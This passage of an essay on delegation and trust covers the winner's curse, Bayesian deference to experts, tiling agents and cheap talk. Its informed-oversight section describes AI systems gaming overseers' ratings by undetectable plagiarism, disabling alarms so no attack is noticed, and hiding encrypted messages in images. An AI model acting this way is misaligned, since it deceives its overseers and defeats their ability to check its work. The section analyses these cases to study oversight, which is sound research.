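Honest sellers also lose from this. Similarly, a house buyer who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that her agent's interests are opposed to hers will refuse his proposal even if he is helpful and the house is sound. Private information can therefore leave her worse off even when nobody uses it against her.

In an auction, a bidder can suffer from a selection effect that no one intended. Suppose four companies bid for the right to drill for oil at a site that would be worth the same to any of them. Each company's estimate of its value is wrong by up to £10 million either way, with every error in that range equally likely. If they all bid what they think the site is worth, the company with the largest upward error wins, and on average it pays £6 million too much. With nine bidders, the average rises to £8 million. This is called the winner's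 curse. It resembles the optimiser's curse, except that the winner made only one estimate. That estimate was right on average when the company made it, but an estimate that turns out to be the highest of four is on average too high. A careful bidder therefore asks what the site would be worth if hers were the highest bid, and bids less. A house buyer can reason similarly about a house that several well-informed people have already turned down.

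*Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) applies this reasoning to an extreme case. Risk-averse traders have already made every exchange that would benefit them all, given their shared information, and each then learns something in private. Milgrom and Stokey prove that the traders can never agree to any further trade, even though they now have different opinions about what things are worth. Each trader's willingness to accept a trade is evidence that it is bad for whoever is on the other side.

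In a simple game, two players each draw a ticket numbered from 1 to 100 and see only their own. They can swap tickets if both agree, and each then receives the number of pounds on the ticket they hold. Both care only about their average winnings.

1. A player who holds 30 notices that the average ticket pays £50.50, so she would like to swap. On this reasoning, everyone with a ticket of 50 or less would.
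2. But then the other player will offer a swap only with a ticket of 50 or less. These average £25.50, so she should swap only if she holds 25 or less.
3. If the other player also sees this, the tickets on offer average £13, and she should swap only with 12 or less.
4. Repeating the step lowers the limit to 6, then 3, then 1. Someone who holds ticket 1 can't lose by swapping, but the only tickets she could get in return are also 1s.

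Players who stop after one or two steps of reasoning will still swap. Milgrom and Stokey explain that their result depends on common knowledge that the trade is acceptable to everyone, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. People seldom reason that far, which may partly explain why they trade on differences of opinion so often.

The theorem doesn't imply that a principal should refuse every proposal, because it assumes that private information is the only remaining source of gain. Delegation usually offers other gains, such as options she had no time to find. Even trade for purely informational reasons can happen when the value of something depends on what its new owner does with it, as with a controlling stake in a company. The theorem applies most directly when the agent can gain only what she loses. In that case, his wanting her to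 accept a proposal is reason enough to refuse it, even if it looks good to her.

### The informed oversight problem

AI researchers face the selection effect when they train a system by rating its behaviour. An overseer, who is the principal here, gives the system a reward for each action, and the training makes the kinds of actions she rewarded more common. Paul Christiano asked how she can give the right rewards when the system may know more about an action than she does, and called this the informed oversight problem. Being more intelligent than the system may not be enough for her to solve it.

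*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) uses Christiano's example of plagiarism to show that an overseer may fail to catch a system's cheating even if she is much more intelligent than it is. Suppose a system has learnt to write from a large collection of human novels, and the overseer rewards it for writing an original one. It could reword an existing novel by some simple scheme that a text search would miss. The overseer would notice the copying at once if she compared the two books, but only the system knows which book it copied. If the collection contains a million novels and each comparison takes a minute, checking them all would take her almost two years without a break.

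This reverses premise 2, that the principal can evaluate an option more easily than she can find it. As Christiano pointed out, some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect.

In his other example, which has higher stakes, someone asks an AI system to protect her computer network and rewards it when she concludes that nobody has attacked her. The system looks for actions that will lead her to this conclusion. Some of them stop attacks, and others disable whatever she would have used to notice them. Even if she can see every bit of data the system sends, she may not be able to tell which kind of action she is looking at.

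jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, states exactly what the overseer needs. Write R(*o*) for her rating of option *o*. The agent will do its best for her by aiming at a high rating if, for every option,

E_A[R(*o*)] = E_A[u(*o*)]

where E_A is an average by the agent's beliefs. In words, the agent must be unable to predict whether she will rate any particular option too high or too low. Her ratings can still be very inaccurate. If she added or subtracted 20 from each rating by the toss of a coin, the agent could not exploit the errors, because it couldn't foresee them. But an agent with the mining maps knows that her rating of +4 is 54 too high for every flawed house and 6 too low for every sound one.

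The overseer's ratings have to be good relative to what the agent knows, and being more intelligent overall doesn't guarantee this. A grandmaster who glances at a chess position may miss a trap that a club player found after studying it for an hour. To rate the agent's actions reliably, the overseer has to know each fact the agent knows that bears on the value of those actions, or something that makes that fact irrelevant.

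Some of jessicat's examples come from puzzles and codes:

- The agent has to fill in part of a Sudoku that has many solutions, in such a way that someone could still complete it. It solves the whole puzzle and hands over a few of the numbers. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but most of her solutions will differ from the agent's, so they don't tell her whether these numbers fit into one.
- The agent has to produce pictures of cats that contain no secret messages. A message can be hidden in tiny variations of colour that are invisible to the eye.
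- A one-way function is a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. The agent has to produce a result that comes from an input beginning with 111. It can choose such an input and calculate the result in an instant, while the overseer, who sees only the result, can't tell what the input was.

Taylor and colleagues explain why the second case can defeat any realistic overseer. The agent can encrypt its message with a public key, which lets anyone write a coded message that only the holder of the matching private key can read. Without that key, the message looks like the random variation in an ordinary picture. The overseer therefore has to give every picture the same score, just as the house buyer had to rate every house at +4, so she either rewards pictures that contain messages or fails to reward those that don't.

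The agent has more reason to share what it knows in some of these cases than in others. A commenter on Arbital's *Informed oversight* points out that in the Sudoku and one-way function examples, an agent with a good option can prove it by revealing the full solution or the input, and has good reason to. There is no short proof that a picture is free of messages. There can be a short proof that it contains one, but an agent that wants its picture accepted won't provide it. The commenter therefore asks how the overseer can get the agent to produce arguments against its own proposal.

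### Unseen facts and undrawn conclusions

The estate agent's maps are empirical private information, meaning facts about the world that he has observed and the buyer hasn't. If she saw the maps, she would know what he knows. Private information can also be computational, meaning conclusions that only one of them has worked out from data they both have. In chess, both players see the whole board, but one may have worked out that a certain move loses twelve moves later.

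Showing the principal the data closes the first kind of gap but does nothing about the second. An agent could truthfully tell a weak player that it has hidden nothing from her, then offer her a losing move that she would rate as highly as any other. If it always chose a losing move when one was available, the calculation would be the same as for the houses.

The boundary is less clear than the chess example suggests. A public key determines its private key, so an overseer with unlimited computing power could read any message the agent had hidden in a picture. In that sense, her ignorance is entirely computational. In practice, the calculation could take longer than the age of the universe, so she is as badly off as if the agent had locked the key in a safe. The plagiarised novel is a mixed case, since she may own all million books and lack only the time to compare them.

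Standard economic models leave out computational private information because, like expected utility theory, they assume an ideal reasoner who has already drawn every conclusion. The selection effect doesn't depend on this assumption. The principal only needs to estimate how much more often the agent would propose a move if it were a losing one, and she can do this without finding the losing line herself.

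### Knowledge that nobody has stated

A procedure can also contain knowledge that nobody has put into words. Suppose a bank has records of 100,000 old loans. It starts with a formula that uses 50 facts about a borrower to predict whether he will repay, and repeatedly adjusts the weight of each fact until the predictions fit the records. The finished formula may be very accurate because it reflects regularities in how people borrow. The bank's staff can read every weight and every record and still be unable to say what those regularities are.

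Training an AI system works in much the same way, with vastly more weights. It keeps changes that lead to better-rated actions, so the system can gain useful knowledge that no person supplied. The overseer could study the same data, but she might not learn the same things from it. If the system gives an explanation, she may not be able to check it, because what the system learnt may be a complicated pattern across thousands of cases rather than a reason it could state.

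People often discover that something works long before they discover why, so they are right to treat past success as evidence. But a principal who selects a procedure for its past success is selecting for what looked like success. Suppose a company tries 100 ways of configuring its network, each for one month, and somebody attacks it every month. Ten configurations stop the attacks, five disable the alarm and 85 do neither. The alarm stays silent for 15 of them, so if the company picks one of these at random, there is a one in three chance that it has picked a network with no working alarm. A longer trial won't help, because the alarm will stay silent in the second month too. If disabling the alarm is cheaper than stopping attacks, a company that picks the cheapest silent configuration will always pick one that disables the alarm.

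No agent in this example wants to deceive anyone, and the company could make the same mistake without delegating anything. Delegation makes the mistake more dangerous because a capable agent can try far more configurations, including strange ones that the company's staff would never have considered. The agent may also learn to tell which configurations stop attacks and which only silence the alarm, while the company can't.

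### Accepting only what she understands

The principal could ask the agent to explain its reasons and refuse every proposal whose merits she still doesn't understand. On this view, private information is dangerous only to someone who accepts options on trust, and a cautious principal can do without that information.

Christiano replies that the principal would give up much of what made the agent worth having. Some actions have good results for reasons that are very hard to discover, and she would never be able to take them. In his example, an AI system proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. If people approve the design, they are relying on the system. If they always refuse such designs, they permanently give up a large range of things it could do for them. Better tools might later help them understand these designs,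 but by then a more capable system would have proposals that were even harder to understand.

How much the principal gives up by refusing proposals she doesn't understand depends on the same quantities as before. Suppose the best option she understands is worth 4, and the agent proposes one she doesn't understand, worth 10 if the agent is helpful and −50 if it is opposed. She should refuse if *p*, the probability that the agent is opposed, is above 0.10. If a more capable agent could offer her 100 instead of 10, with the worst outcome still −50, she should refuse only if *p* is above 0.64. But a more capable agent may also be able to do more harm. If the worst outcome were −5,000 and the best still 100, she should refuse if *p* is above 0.019. Refusing what she can't understand is therefore a good policy when a bad proposal could ruin her, but it can make her give up a lot when the most she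 could lose is small.

It is also hard to say when the principal understands a proposal. Every action has some consequences she can't foresee, so if she had to understand them all, she would refuse every proposal. If she only has to understand the important ones, she needs to know which those are, but a buyer who has never heard of mine shafts doesn't know that they matter.

She might ask herself how much she would approve of the action if it had been her own idea, but this test leaves out the selection effect. Her own decisions also sometimes go wrong, and she already accepts that risk. But when she thinks of a plan herself, she usually has some idea of why it should work, and nothing has selected it for consequences she can't foresee. An opposed agent may propose the identical plan precisely because of those consequences. A house is worth +4 if she happened to pick it and −50 if the opposed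 agent picked it for her, and imagining that she found it herself doesn't change who picked it.

Explanations have a similar weakness. An agent with harmful aims can search for a plan that serves them and also has a respectable justification, and then present both. Training might remove such aims, since an agent that cared only about the overseer's approval would earn more of it than one that also pursued something else. Even then, the overseer would have an agent like the one that shows buyers large gardens. It could give her only true reasons for liking the house and still not mention the shaft, so she would need someone else to tell her about it.

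## Trusting the agent's judgement instead of checking its choices

The house buyer couldn't tell sound houses from unsound ones, so whether she should buy the house the agent offered depended on why he chose it. If she had known that he wanted exactly what she wanted, she could have bought it without seeing his maps. The rest of this section assumes that the agent shares the principal's aims. The principal still has to decide whether the agent's judgement is good enough to act on when she can't check the choice itself.

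### Free information never lowers expected utility

A patient thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that her infection is bacterial and a 70 per cent chance that it is viral. An antibiotic is worth 6 to her if the infection is bacterial and −2 if it is viral, because of the side effects. Doing nothing is worth 0. A free test gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time, whichever infection she has.

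| Infection | Test result | Probability | Utility if she takes the drug regardless | Utility if she takes it only after a positive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial | Positive | 0.27 | 6 | 6 |
| Bacterial | Negative | 0.03 | 6 | 0 |
| Viral | Positive | 0.07 | −2 | −2 |
| Viral | Negative | 0.63 | −2 | 0 |
| **Average** | | | **0.40** | **1.48** |

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information can never lower expected utility for someone who updates by Bayes' rule and then picks the best option. Let *a*\* be the option she would choose now. Whatever result *e* she gets, the option she chooses afterwards is at least as good, given *e*, as *a*\* would have been:

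max E[u(a) | e] ≥ E[u(a\*) | e]

If she averages both sides over all possible results, the left side becomes the value of looking before she chooses and the right side the value of choosing now. Looking first is strictly better if some result would lead her to an option she now considers worse.

Suppose a doctor has seen the test result and the patient hasn't. He started from the same probabilities as she did, he knows everything she knows, and he wants what she wants. He will prescribe the drug after a positive test and not otherwise, as she would have done if she had seen the result. Letting him decide is therefore worth 1.48 to her. She doesn't need to see the result, know how the test works or understand his prescription.

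The guarantee no longer holds if the doctor lacks information that she has. Suppose she is allergic to the drug, so that it is worth −20 to her in either case, and he doesn't know. He prescribes it 34 per cent of the time, so delegating is worth −6.8. She should tell him what she knows before she delegates the decision. It is also a problem if his starting probabilities differ from hers. If he initially thought that 90 per cent of such infections were bacterial, a negative test would lower his estimate only to 50 per cent. He would prescribe the drug whatever the test showed, and her expected utility, by her own probabilities, would be back at 0.40.

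Good's theorem also assumes that nobody else reacts to what she or the agent knows. In the used-car market, buyers refused to trade because they knew sellers were better informed, and both sides were worse off.

A patient seldom knows what probabilities her doctor started from, or exactly what evidence he has seen since. Philosophers who study deference therefore look for a condition that she can apply without this knowledge. They call the agent an expert and ask how the patient's probabilities should relate to the expert's, whatever those turn out to be.

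### An expert who might not be the expert

The simplest condition is that she would adopt the expert's probabilities if she learnt what they were. Philosophers call this principle Reflection. If P is her probability function and Q is a set of probabilities the expert might have, then for every claim A,

P(A | the expert's probabilities are Q) = Q(A)

A principal who satisfies this can safely delegate. She would adopt the expert's probabilities, whatever they were, once she learnt them, so she would also agree with the expert about which option is best. Good's proof then applies as before, with the expert's opinion in place of the test result.

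Reflection fails when the expert is unsure of its own expertise. Suppose the patient will follow whichever of two doctors is the better diagnostician, but doesn't know which one that is. Dr Adams thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that he is better and a 20 per cent chance that Dr Brown is. If the patient then learns that Adams is better, according to Reflection she should adopt all his probabilities, including the 80 per cent. But she now knows that he is better, so her probability for this has to be 100 per cent.

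Dorst and colleagues call an expert modest if it is less than certain that its own opinions are the expert's. They explain that nobody can satisfy Reflection while giving any chance to the expert being modest. Requiring Reflection would therefore rule out a lot of sensible deference, since a good doctor ought to allow that a colleague may be better. Evidence can also be modest, because it can support a conclusion while leaving some doubt about how strongly it does so. In *Evidence*, an earlier paper by Kevin Dorst, someone discovers that it is rational, given her evidence, to be 70 per cent confident that a plane is safe. If her evidence was modest, she has learnt something that it left open, so 70 per cent may no longer be the right level of confidence, even though it seems the obvious one.

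### A repair that lets in the anti-expert

The philosophers Ned Hall, David Lewis and Adam Elga proposed a repair. When the patient learns that Adams is the better doctor, she learns something that Adams himself doesn't know. She should therefore adopt the opinions he would have if someone told him too. This principle is New Reflection:

P(A | the expert's probabilities are Q) = Q(A | the expert's probabilities are Q)

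New Reflection removes the contradiction, because Adams, once told that he was the better doctor, would also be certain of it. But it permits deference to an expert who is always wrong. In an example from Dorst and colleagues, there are two possible states, *a* and *b*, which the principal considers equally likely. The expert gives a probability of only 0.2 to whichever state is actual. Suppose a bet on the correct state wins 1 and a bet on the other loses 1.

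| True state | Expert's probability for *a* | Expert's probability for *b* | Expert bets on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.2 | 0.8 | *b* | −1 |
| *b* | 0.8 | 0.2 | *a* | −1 |

If the principal learns that the expert's probabilities are those in the first row, she can conclude that the state is *a*. The expert would conclude the same if it learnt that these were its own probabilities. The same reasoning applies to the second row, so New Reflection holds. But if the principal lets this expert bet for her, she is certain to lose 1, while either bet she could choose herself is worth 0 on average.

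New Reflection restricts only what the expert would think after learning which opinions are the expert's, but the expert has to bet before it learns this. This expert is a terrible delegate but an excellent adviser, because if the principal could hear its opinion first, she would bet the other way and always win.

### Preferring the agent's choice in every decision

Dorst and colleagues propose defining deference in terms of delegation. The principal defers to an agent if, for every possible set of options, she expects at least as much utility from the option the agent would choose for her as from any option she could pick herself. They call this condition Value. The agent chooses using its own probabilities and her utilities.

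Value is hard to check directly, because there are infinitely many sets of options. Dorst and colleagues proved that it is equivalent to total trust, which refers only to estimates. Let X be any quantity whose value depends on the state, such as the profit from an investment, and let E_A(X) be the agent's expectation of it. The principal totally trusts the agent if, for every X and every number *t*,

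E[X | E_A(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

If she learns that the agent expects a profit of at least £1,000, then she should expect at least £1,000 too. She may expect much more, and she doesn't have to match the agent's exact figure.

It is easy to prove that Value implies total trust. Offer the agent a choice between nothing and X − t, meaning that the principal receives X and pays *t*. The agent can take the deal whenever it expects X to be at least *t*. By Value, letting it decide must be worth at least as much to her as nothing, so the deals it takes can't lose her anything on average:

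E[X − t | E_A(X) ≥ t] ≥ 0

Adding *t* to both sides gives total trust.

For the other direction, suppose the agent always has a single favourite among the options and the principal totally trusts the agent, but she still expects some option *a* to beat S, the agent's choice.

1. By total trust, there must be some state in which the agent also expects *a* to beat S. A modest agent can expect this, because it isn't sure which option S will turn out to be. It expects its own favourite in that state to beat S by at least as much.
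2. Compare all the states the principal considers possible, and find the one where the agent expects its favourite to beat S by the largest margin. Call this favourite *f* and the margin *m*, which is above zero.
3. The agent can expect *f* to beat S by at least *m* only in states where *f* is its favourite. In any other state, its real favourite would beat S by more than *m*, which was supposed to be the largest margin.
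4. But where *f* is its favourite, S is *f*, so the true margin is zero. If the principal learnt that the agent expected a margin of at least *m*, she would therefore expect a margin of zero, which contradicts total trust.

A modest agent can pass this test. In the first worked example of delegation, the agent gave 0.8 to state *a* if *a* was true and 0.9 to *b* if *b* was true. The principal totally trusts that agent, even though Reflection fails because she would become certain of the state on hearing its opinion.

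Dorst and colleagues also worked out which opinions the agent may have. Someone who held one of the agent's possible opinions might revise it on learning that it was the agent's. The original opinion has to be a weighted average of the revised one and the other opinions that the original treats as possible for the agent. In the example, the agent's 0.8 for state *a* meets this condition because it lies between the revised value of 1 and the 0.1 the agent would have if *b* were true. The anti-expert's 0.2 fails because it doesn't lie between 1 and 0.8.

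The principal's own opinion also has to be a weighted average of the opinions she thinks the agent might hold. Suppose she is 95 per cent sure of *a* and can take a bet that wins 1 if *a* is true and loses 5 if *b* is. Its expected value to her is 0.70. The agent would refuse the bet whichever is true, because it gives *a* a probability of only 0.8 even when *a* is true. She should therefore decide for herself, even though the agent always considers the true state more likely and she doesn't when *b* is true.

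Total trust has to cover quantities as well as yes-or-no claims. Dorst had earlier conjectured that trusting the agent's probabilities, including its conditional ones, was enough, but a computer search found a counterexample with three states. In it, the principal trusts the agent's probability for every claim about the states. Her own probabilities for them are 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, and a bet pays 29, −3 or −13 respectively. She expects to lose 0.26 on this bet, while the agent would expect to gain at least 0.3, whichever state is actual.

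### Expecting the agent to be more accurate

Whether a principal should delegate to an agent she expects to be more accurate than herself depends on how she measures accuracy. A good measure shouldn't reward anyone for misreporting what they think. Measuring accuracy by the size of the error does reward this. Someone who thinks rain is 70 per cent likely expects an error of 0.42 if she reports 70 per cent, but only 0.30 if she reports 100 per cent. If the error is squared, she expects 0.21 from the honest report and 0.30 from the exaggerated one. A measure is strictly proper if everyone expects a better score from reporting their real estimate than from any other report.

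Dorst and colleagues proved that a principal totally trusts an agent about a quantity exactly when she expects its estimate to be more accurate than hers on every strictly proper measure. One direction follows from Value, because choosing an estimate is a decision with accuracy as the payoff. For the other direction, they show that a strictly proper measure can depend almost entirely on which side of a given threshold an estimate falls. If the principal doesn't trust the agent at that threshold, she expects its estimate to be less accurate than hers on that measure.

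The word "every" is essential here. In another of their examples, the agent will be either 90 or 40 per cent sure of a claim, and the principal thinks the two are equally likely. The claim is true 80 per cent of the time when the agent is 90 per cent sure, and always false when it is 40 per cent sure. The principal's own probability is 0.4, so she expects a squared error of 0.24 from herself and 0.165 from the agent. Suppose a bet wins 3 if the claim is true and loses 17 if it is false. The agent takes the bet when it is 90 per cent sure, and she expects to lose 1 each time it does, whereas she would have refused the bet herself. A better average score therefore isn't enough to justify delegating every decision, and forecasters' records usually include just one kind of score.

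### Trusting someone about the rain

Hardly anyone deserves trust on every question. A principal may want a weather forecaster to decide for her only about rain, so she needs total trust only for quantities that depend on whether it rains. This condition is weaker than Reflection, even if the forecaster has no doubts about her own expertise.

Alice, the somewhat overconfident forecaster, is the example *Local Trust* uses. You believe the following about her:

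| Alice's confidence in rain | How often she has it | How often it then rains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

If you learn that the agent is exactly 75 per cent confident, you become only 70 per cent confident. But if you learn only that she is at least 75 per cent confident, you become exactly 75 per cent confident, because the days when she is certain make up for her overconfidence on the others. Total trust requires only this second response.

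You can see the effect on bets of different sizes. Suppose a bet pays 1 if it rains and costs *t* whether or not it rains, so it is worth taking if the chance of rain is above *t*. Overall, you think there is a 40 per cent chance of rain.

| Cost of the bet | You decide without hearing Alice | Alice decides | You decide after hearing Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
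| 0.72 | 0 | 0.012 | 0.019 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Alice makes a mistake only when the bet costs between 0.70 and 0.75. At 0.72, she loses you an average of 0.02 on days when she is 75 per cent confident, but gains you 0.28 on days when she is certain. These gains more than make up for the losses, so you are better off letting her decide, whatever the bet costs. If she were never certain, nothing would offset the losses, and you would be better off not letting her handle bets in that range.

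A bookmaker could exploit Alice with a different kind of bet. Suppose a bet on rain costs 0.72 and is called off unless her forecast is exactly 75 per cent. She would accept it, and you would expect to lose. But this bet depends on her forecast as well as on the rain, so it falls outside the subject on which you trust her. If you trusted her on such bets too, you would have to match her figures exactly. For an expert who is certain of its own expertise, preferring its choice in every decision amounts to Reflection.

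Most real decisions depend on more than one subject. Whether a patient should have an operation depends on how likely it is to succeed, which the surgeon knows best, and on how months of recovery would affect her work and family, which he may know little about. He can satisfy local trust on the first question and still be the wrong person to decide. She could ask him for the chance of success and decide herself, or tell him enough about her life for him to decide. The theory of local trust is also incomplete. Dorst and colleagues conjecture that trusting an agent about a subject is equivalent to preferring its choice in every decision that depends only on that subject. They have proved that the preference implies the trust, but not that the trust implies the preference.

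### Replacing one's own evidence or adding to it

Suppose the principal hears the agent's opinion before she acts. Some philosophers, including Linda Zagzebski, hold that an authority's view should replace the principal's own reasons. Others hold that the principal should weigh it along with her other evidence.

Good's theorem implies that an ideal reasoner should add the agent's opinion to her own evidence, because that opinion is free information. Replacing her own judgement with the agent's is just as good only if she satisfies Reflection, since her other evidence then makes no further difference.

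People who aren't ideal reasoners can make worse decisions by adding their own evidence to an agent's advice. In the earlier example, the traveller's guide picks the correct road 80 per cent of the time. If the traveller also has a hunch that is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the guide, then the odds are 8 to 3 in favour of the guide when the two disagree. She should therefore still follow him, and she will be right on 80 per cent of trips, the same as if she had no hunch. But if she thinks her hunches are right 90 per cent of the time, she will follow them whenever they disagree with the guide, and she will be right on only 60 per cent of trips.

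A traveller who sees a sign that the coast road is closed shouldn't ignore it, though. She could follow the guide by default and overrule him only when she feels certain. Suppose she overrules him on one trip in ten. Her overall accuracy rises to 81 per cent if she is right on 90 per cent of those trips, but falls to 79 per cent if she is right on only 70 per cent of them. Whether she should keep the power to overrule him depends on how often she is right when she feels certain, and she can find that out only by keeping a record.

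The person delegating also has to know what the agent has already taken into account. Suppose a patient and her doctor both start by giving her a 50 per cent chance of having a disease. Her symptoms are three times as likely if she has it as if she doesn't, and her test result is four times as likely. A doctor who knows about both will tell her the chance is 92 per cent. If she then adjusts this figure for her symptoms, she counts them twice and arrives at 97 per cent. If the doctor has seen only the test result, he will tell her 80 per cent, and she is right to adjust this for her symptoms, which brings it to 92 per cent.

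Replacement has another disadvantage when she deals with the same agent for years. If she stops forming her own opinion, she has nothing to compare the agent's judgement with and may not notice when it gets worse. She can avoid this by writing down her own estimate before she hears the agent's, even if she then acts on the agent's. Once she learns the answers, she can compare how accurate the two sets of estimates were.

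### When the principal can't work out what to expect

To apply total trust, the principal has to know what she would expect X to be if she learnt that the agent expected at least *t*. So far she has been an ideal reasoner, who can always work this out, but a real chess player deciding whether to rely on a program can't calculate how good its choice is.

She can still count results. Suppose the program has given itself at least a 90 per cent chance of winning in 200 past positions, and it won 184 of them, or 92 per cent. This is evidence for total trust at the threshold of 90 per cent, and she can collect it without understanding the moves. She would have to repeat this for other thresholds, and the past positions would have to be similar to the ones she cares about now.

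Trusting an agent on its track record becomes difficult when a mistake would do great harm. If the person delegating needs the agent to fail less than once in 1,000 cases, she has to see it succeed about 3,000 times in a row before she can be 95 per cent confident that it meets that standard.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power can learn in this way. It treats probabilities as prices in a market. For example, suppose a contract pays 1 if the billionth digit of π is a 7. If nobody in the market has calculated the digit yet, a sensible price is about 0.1. Traders are computer programs that look for patterns in the prices and bet against any mispricing they find. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that runs reasonably fast can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only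 a limited amount.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) explains how logical induction relaxes the usual standard of rationality. A common argument for obeying the laws of probability is that a bookmaker could otherwise sell you a set of bets that is certain to lose you money. This is a fair test only if the bookmaker knows no more than you do. Any real person could lose money to a bookmaker who had worked out every consequence of that person's beliefs. Logical induction requires only that nobody can easily take your money this way.

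The theory guarantees good behaviour only in the long run. Demski and colleagues point out that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. A principal who has only just begun to think about a subject may therefore estimate how far to trust an agent on it as poorly as she estimates anything else.

### Trusting a chooser whose choices one can't predict

Researchers on the foundations of AI study a related problem called tiling. According to *Seeking Collaborators*, a project description, the aim is to find out when an agent that can modify its successor, usually the same agent at a later time, will choose to keep certain properties. The broader question is when one intelligence can trust another.

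Early work on tiling used agents that act only on what they can prove. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains why such an agent finds it harder to give another agent general permission to act than to approve a single action. To give general permission, the first agent would have to prove that whatever the second proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system of the usual kind can't prove this even about itself. One remedy is to let the second agent look for proofs but not act. The first agent then keeps the decision, as the principal did when she handed over only the search.

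Demski and colleagues use agents that act on probabilities, for which Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle. They say that one decision-maker trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to make any of a particular set of modifications to the other. In Value, the principal compares the agent's choice with options of her own. Under this definition of trust, she also considers leaving the agent in charge but changing what it would do in certain situations.

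By this definition, a person may be unable to trust even her own later self. Demski and colleagues describe a predictor who is never wrong and who tosses a fair coin. On heads, he asks her for $10. On tails, he gives her $100, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on heads. Before the toss, she can expect to gain $45 on average if she is someone who would pay. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only costs her $10, and under most theories of rational choice she should refuse. So before the toss she would want to bind her later self to pay, even though that self has the same aims and prior beliefs, and more evidence. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which assumes that the payoff in each state depends only on what she chooses in that state. Here the payoff on tails depends on what she would have done on heads.

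To avoid this conflict, Demski and colleagues give their agent updateless decision theory. It takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learnt anything. They then prove that such an agent has no reason to fix its later choices in advance, even if it can't predict them. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Fixing a later choice is worth the same to the agent as making that choice later of its own accord.
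2. This is worth no more than the best possible combination of a present action and a later one.
3. The agent expects to do at least as well as this if it picks, when the time comes, whichever later action belongs to the best combination.
4. It knows that its later self will pick whatever looks best then, and it is certain that this will also be the action that belongs to the best combination. So it expects to gain nothing by fixing the choice now.

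Demski and colleagues call the third step Faith in Joint Argmax and acknowledge that it is a strong assumption. The agent must know, or overestimate, how good its later action will be, though it needn't know which action it will choose. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The optimiser's curse is a specific reason to doubt this assumption, unless the agent has already corrected its ratings.

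*Understanding Trust* presents its results as preliminary sketches. An unreviewed note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, claims that the third step can be weakened. The agent may then expect somewhat less from its later choice than the best combination would give, as long as the average shortfall disappears as it learns. Demski's second paper, *Communication & Trust*, changes a different assumption. *Understanding Trust* treated actions that modify the agent as a special class whose effects are known and certain. In *Communication & Trust*, every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. This is closer to ordinary delegation, since a principal who only means to question or supervise an agent may also change how it thinks.

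The proof is of limited help to a human principal, because both choosers in it start from the same probabilities and follow the same decision rule. These conditions are much like those that made the doctor a safe delegate. Demski's current work drops some of them. According to *Abram Demski*, from MATS (a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers), one logical inductor in the project represents human progress in science and philosophy and another represents the progress of AI, and the aim is to work out when one should trust the other.

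Demski and colleagues expect that even in the most realistic version of their theory, an agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent modification is, because it will never have seen all the consequences. A principal who delegates permanently has the same problem, since the results arrive too late for her to use.

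## Delegating to an informed agent whose aims differ

The patient could leave the prescription to her doctor because he wanted what she wanted. Many agents know more than the principal but want something slightly different. An agent's bias is the distance between the choice it prefers and the choice the principal would prefer given the same information. If the bias is small enough, the principal should still let the agent decide. Economists have a standard model for working out how small it has to be.

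### A manager who wants a bigger budget

Suppose the owner of a chain of shops has to set next year's advertising budget. The best budget for her is θ, in millions of pounds, and she thinks it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Her manager knows θ, but he would like to spend *b* more than that. If the budget is *y*, the two of them lose

owner: (y − θ)²  manager: (y − θ − b)²

Because the distance is squared, doubling an error makes it four times as bad. The owner knows *b* and can't use bonuses to change what the manager wants.

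Let *b* be 0.1, or £100,000. If the owner ignores the manager, her best choice is 0.5, and her average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If she lets him decide, he always spends 0.1 too much, so she loses 0.1², or 0.01, whatever θ is. Delegating reduces her average loss by almost nine tenths, although he never picks the budget she would pick if she knew θ. In general, full delegation gives her a smaller average loss than deciding uninformed when *b*² is less than 1/12, or *b* is below about 0.289.

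### Why she can't simply ask him

The owner might prefer to ask the manager for θ and set the budget herself. But if she believed whatever he told her, he would add 0.1 to the true figure. If she subtracted 0.1 from his figure, he would add 0.2. She can't check what he says, so she can't rely on any exact figure from him.

She can rely on a vaguer statement. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send and impossible to verify. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much of it a listener can believe. They looked for equilibria, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour, and found that in every equilibrium the informed party in effect reveals only which of several intervals the true state lies in.

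With a bias of 0.1, the manager can say "low" when θ is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The owner then chooses the middle of the interval, which is 0.15 or 0.65. When θ is exactly 0.3, he would like to spend 0.4, which is equally far from both. For any lower θ he prefers 0.15 and for any higher θ he prefers 0.65, so he has no reason to lie. On average, she loses

(0.3³ + 0.7³) / 12 = 0.031

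He can't be more precise than this. He will report honestly only if each interval is 4*b* (here 0.4) longer than the one below it. Three intervals would need a total length of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the whole range is only 1. Once *b* reaches 0.25, even two intervals don't fit, and his advice is worthless.

The owner therefore loses three times as much by taking the manager's advice as by letting him decide. In this model, full delegation is better than advice whenever *b* is below 0.289. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, concluded more generally that a principal should hand control to a better-informed agent, rather than ask for its advice, unless their aims differ too much relative to her uncertainty.

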